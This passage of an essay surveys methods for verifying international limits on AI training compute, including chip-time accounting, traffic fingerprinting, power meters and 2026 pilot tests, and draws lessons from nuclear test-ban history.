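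Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s has to account for their use over 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. At 35 per cent of the chips' peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3.3 million chip-days, so the operator could rule one out by accounting for just over 67 per cent of the total. The share rises to about 97 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and to about 99.7 per cent for 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The operator therefore has to reveal more of its lawful work when the threshold is lower.

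#### Checking secret records

Monitors have to confirm the entries without learning the operator's secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, propose a data centre that both countries build, inspect and guard together. A check would take four steps:

1. As the operator's chips work, a device records a short fingerprint of the code, data and model. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but changing any of them would change it.
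2. The monitoring country later chooses some of the work to check, and the operator sends the original files, encrypted, to the shared data centre.
3. Computers there recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that the files are the ones the operator really used, then test whether the work followed the rules.
4. The shared data centre releases only the result.

The fingerprints could come from the chips. Some leading AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden while proving what code ran. But nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese official could not be certain that an American chip had no hidden function, and an American official would have the same doubt about a Huawei chip.

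The alternative is to fingerprint the network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this where a data centre connects to the outside world, because one device there can cover many chips. American inspectors did something similar at the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They X-rayed departing containers large enough to hold a banned missile, so they did not have to search the factory.

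*If you can't trust then verify* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a draft scheme by Naci Cankaya that avoids shared electronics. An optical splitter with no electronics divides the light in the data centre's fibre-optic cable, so each country can process a copy of the traffic on its own computers. The monitoring country's computer inside the building may send out only fingerprints and signatures, and the operator checks every message before it leaves. Monitors then pick outputs at random for a closer check in a sealed room on site.

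Automatic checks can cover far more of the evidence than inspectors could. In 1963 the Americans were asking to visit seven tremors a year out of perhaps 75. If monitors find no violations in *n* random checks, they can be 95 per cent confident that violations make up less than about 3/*n* of the total. With 300 checks a day, that limit is about 1 per cent of the day's traffic.

But a secret training run might send nothing out of the building for weeks, leaving no output to sample, so monitors would still have to account for the chips' time. The Joint Chiefs made much the same objection to inspections in 1965. According to the post, Cankaya also designed the scheme mainly for inference. Training would be harder to check because the computers exchange data constantly and repeating part of a run might occupy the whole data centre.

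### How ready the methods are

None of the three reports finds a complete system ready to install. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with relatively little preparation. However, they think operators could probably get around chip features, taps and sensors until researchers solve a long list of problems. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, but new features inside chips would take several years to spread.

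Scher and Thiergart also say that most methods need years of research, but they are still hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately and install cameras to make sure none left the building, without needing tamper-proof chips that report their location.

Another low-technology method is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out. The groups could still answer users' questions, since text can be sent over slow links, but they could not easily train one model together, because training requires chips to keep exchanging large sets of adjustments to the model. Monitors would not need to see any code. But newer training methods need much less communication between groups, so the links might have to be even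 slower.

Granting access can also be very expensive for a country. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what states could do if they did not trust the monitoring devices. They could let rivals see everything the chips were doing or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. Switching the chips off would mean losing all the income and services they provide.

#### Tests in 2026

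Researchers have made the most measurable progress with power meters. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published study of how often such meters mistake other work for training. Gargiulo and Kulp then distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, using a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examined the related problem of checking an operator's declarations against a chip's electric current. Its recordings from Nvidia H200 chips include training hidden within declared inference.

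These tests measured individual chips, and a rival government might never get close enough to do that. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that the operator doesn't control, placed on the whole facility's power supply. When thousands of chips train together, they calculate and then exchange results about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The study concludes that a meter can detect this rhythm even if the operator tries to hide it, and that hiding it is expensive.

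But the meter detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off. If even 3% of lawful jobs looked like training, a data centre that ran 10,000 of them a month would produce 300 false alarms. Monitors would then need a second method to investigate the alarms, as with the unidentified Soviet earthquakes.

Engineers are also testing complete systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A second company, Lucid Computing, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo has an interest in the field's growth, and a rack is far smaller than a site with a million chips,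 but independent attackers should make the results more convincing to outsiders.

Purely mathematical proofs are further off. In principle, an operator could run an agreed test on private data and prove the result correct without showing anyone the data, as Lawfare explains. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems that researchers must solve to make such proofs practical for AI, including developing better number formats and faster hardware.

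### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Better instruments may not lead to agreement, because they can also reveal more secrets. Daley argues that in AI this can become a loop. A government worried about spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side more doubtful about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checking, which increases the fear of spying. AI can speed up the loop, since the same software that detects a forbidden run can infer other things from the data.

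Even a record of total chip use could show, through its dips and surges, when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its equipment fails. Combined with satellite images and job advertisements, it might show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A government handing over records now also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could extract from them.

The history of the test ban only partly supports Daley's argument. American officials asked for fewer inspections as seismology improved, so better remote monitoring reduced the need for access. The Joint Chiefs' position fits the argument better, because they still opposed a total ban after detection had improved enough to meet the earlier American standard.

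Seismometers also posed less risk to secrets than data-centre devices do. A seismometer in Kamchatka would have recorded the movement of the ground and very little about Soviet missiles, which probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept. A network tap copies the traffic that carries a company's models and its customers' data, so its designers have to find a way to verify compliance without revealing either.

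Daley calls this separation filterability and makes it the first of three recommendations. The inspected country should be able to check what a device collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on an inspector's promise to ignore everything else. Researchers have reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but not against a determined state.

The second recommendation is to test doubts before people use them for political ends. Experts would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to consider, try them out, and publish the conclusions and error ranges, but not instructions for cheating. In 1959 the theory of muffled explosions disrupted the talks before anyone had tried it out. An agreed experiment might have shortened that argument, though people who wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons would have found other objections.

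Finally, Daley wants the countries to test instruments jointly before their negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent, but two decades would be far too long for AI, so Daley suggests short cycles of testing that could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. The finished system also needs to work quickly, because if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they are too late to prevent it. The 1963 box, with its records waiting two months for a courier, would have been too slow.

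### Tools ready before a crisis

Panda and McKeon, who specialize in nuclear weapons policy, think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political and expect the same for AI (*Trust, but P(verify)*, 2026). They still recommend doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, also recommends research on methods that both countries can trust.

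Technical work on verification can be worthwhile even when politics is the obstacle, which was roughly the Soviet Union's reason for turning down technical talks in 1965. Political willingness can appear suddenly, as it did in July 1963, and negotiators then have to use what is ready. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can bring rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. They add that states might still cooperate only if they could verify each other's compliance.

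Today, a government that wanted to limit training soon after an AI crisis would have two poor options. It could limit only what satellites can see, or it could ask for inspectors in every large data centre. No rival great powers have agreed within weeks to allow inspectors on their own territory. With tested meters and taps, a quick agreement could also cover training at existing large sites, where outside observation is weakest.

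That would work only if much of the equipment were already in place. Harack and colleagues estimate that devices outside the chips would take several months, which is fast for engineering but longer than the 1963 Moscow talks and the negotiation of the 2013 Syrian agreement combined. Governments could install meters earlier for their own purposes, since many of these methods can also help enforce domestic laws. The Lowy Institute suggests voluntary pilots among Australia's 160 working data centres. After a crisis, two governments whose data centres had such equipment would need to agree on how to share and authenticate the readings, but they would not have to invent the instruments.

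The United States and China would still have to trust each other's devices, and neither would get much assurance from a meter tested only in the other's country. They would probably need an equivalent of the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each measured the other's nuclear explosion with their own equipment. They could run it on a single rack of chips with no secret models on it, long before either was willing to limit anything.

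Even then, instruments at declared sites would not find undeclared sites, and a power meter could not show whether a permitted model was helping to design its successor. Amodo hopes that re-running samples of work could one day prove which model a company was using for its internal research, and that the model had passed agreed safety tests. A quick agreement could then cover some automated research too, but only if both governments had already accepted the tests.
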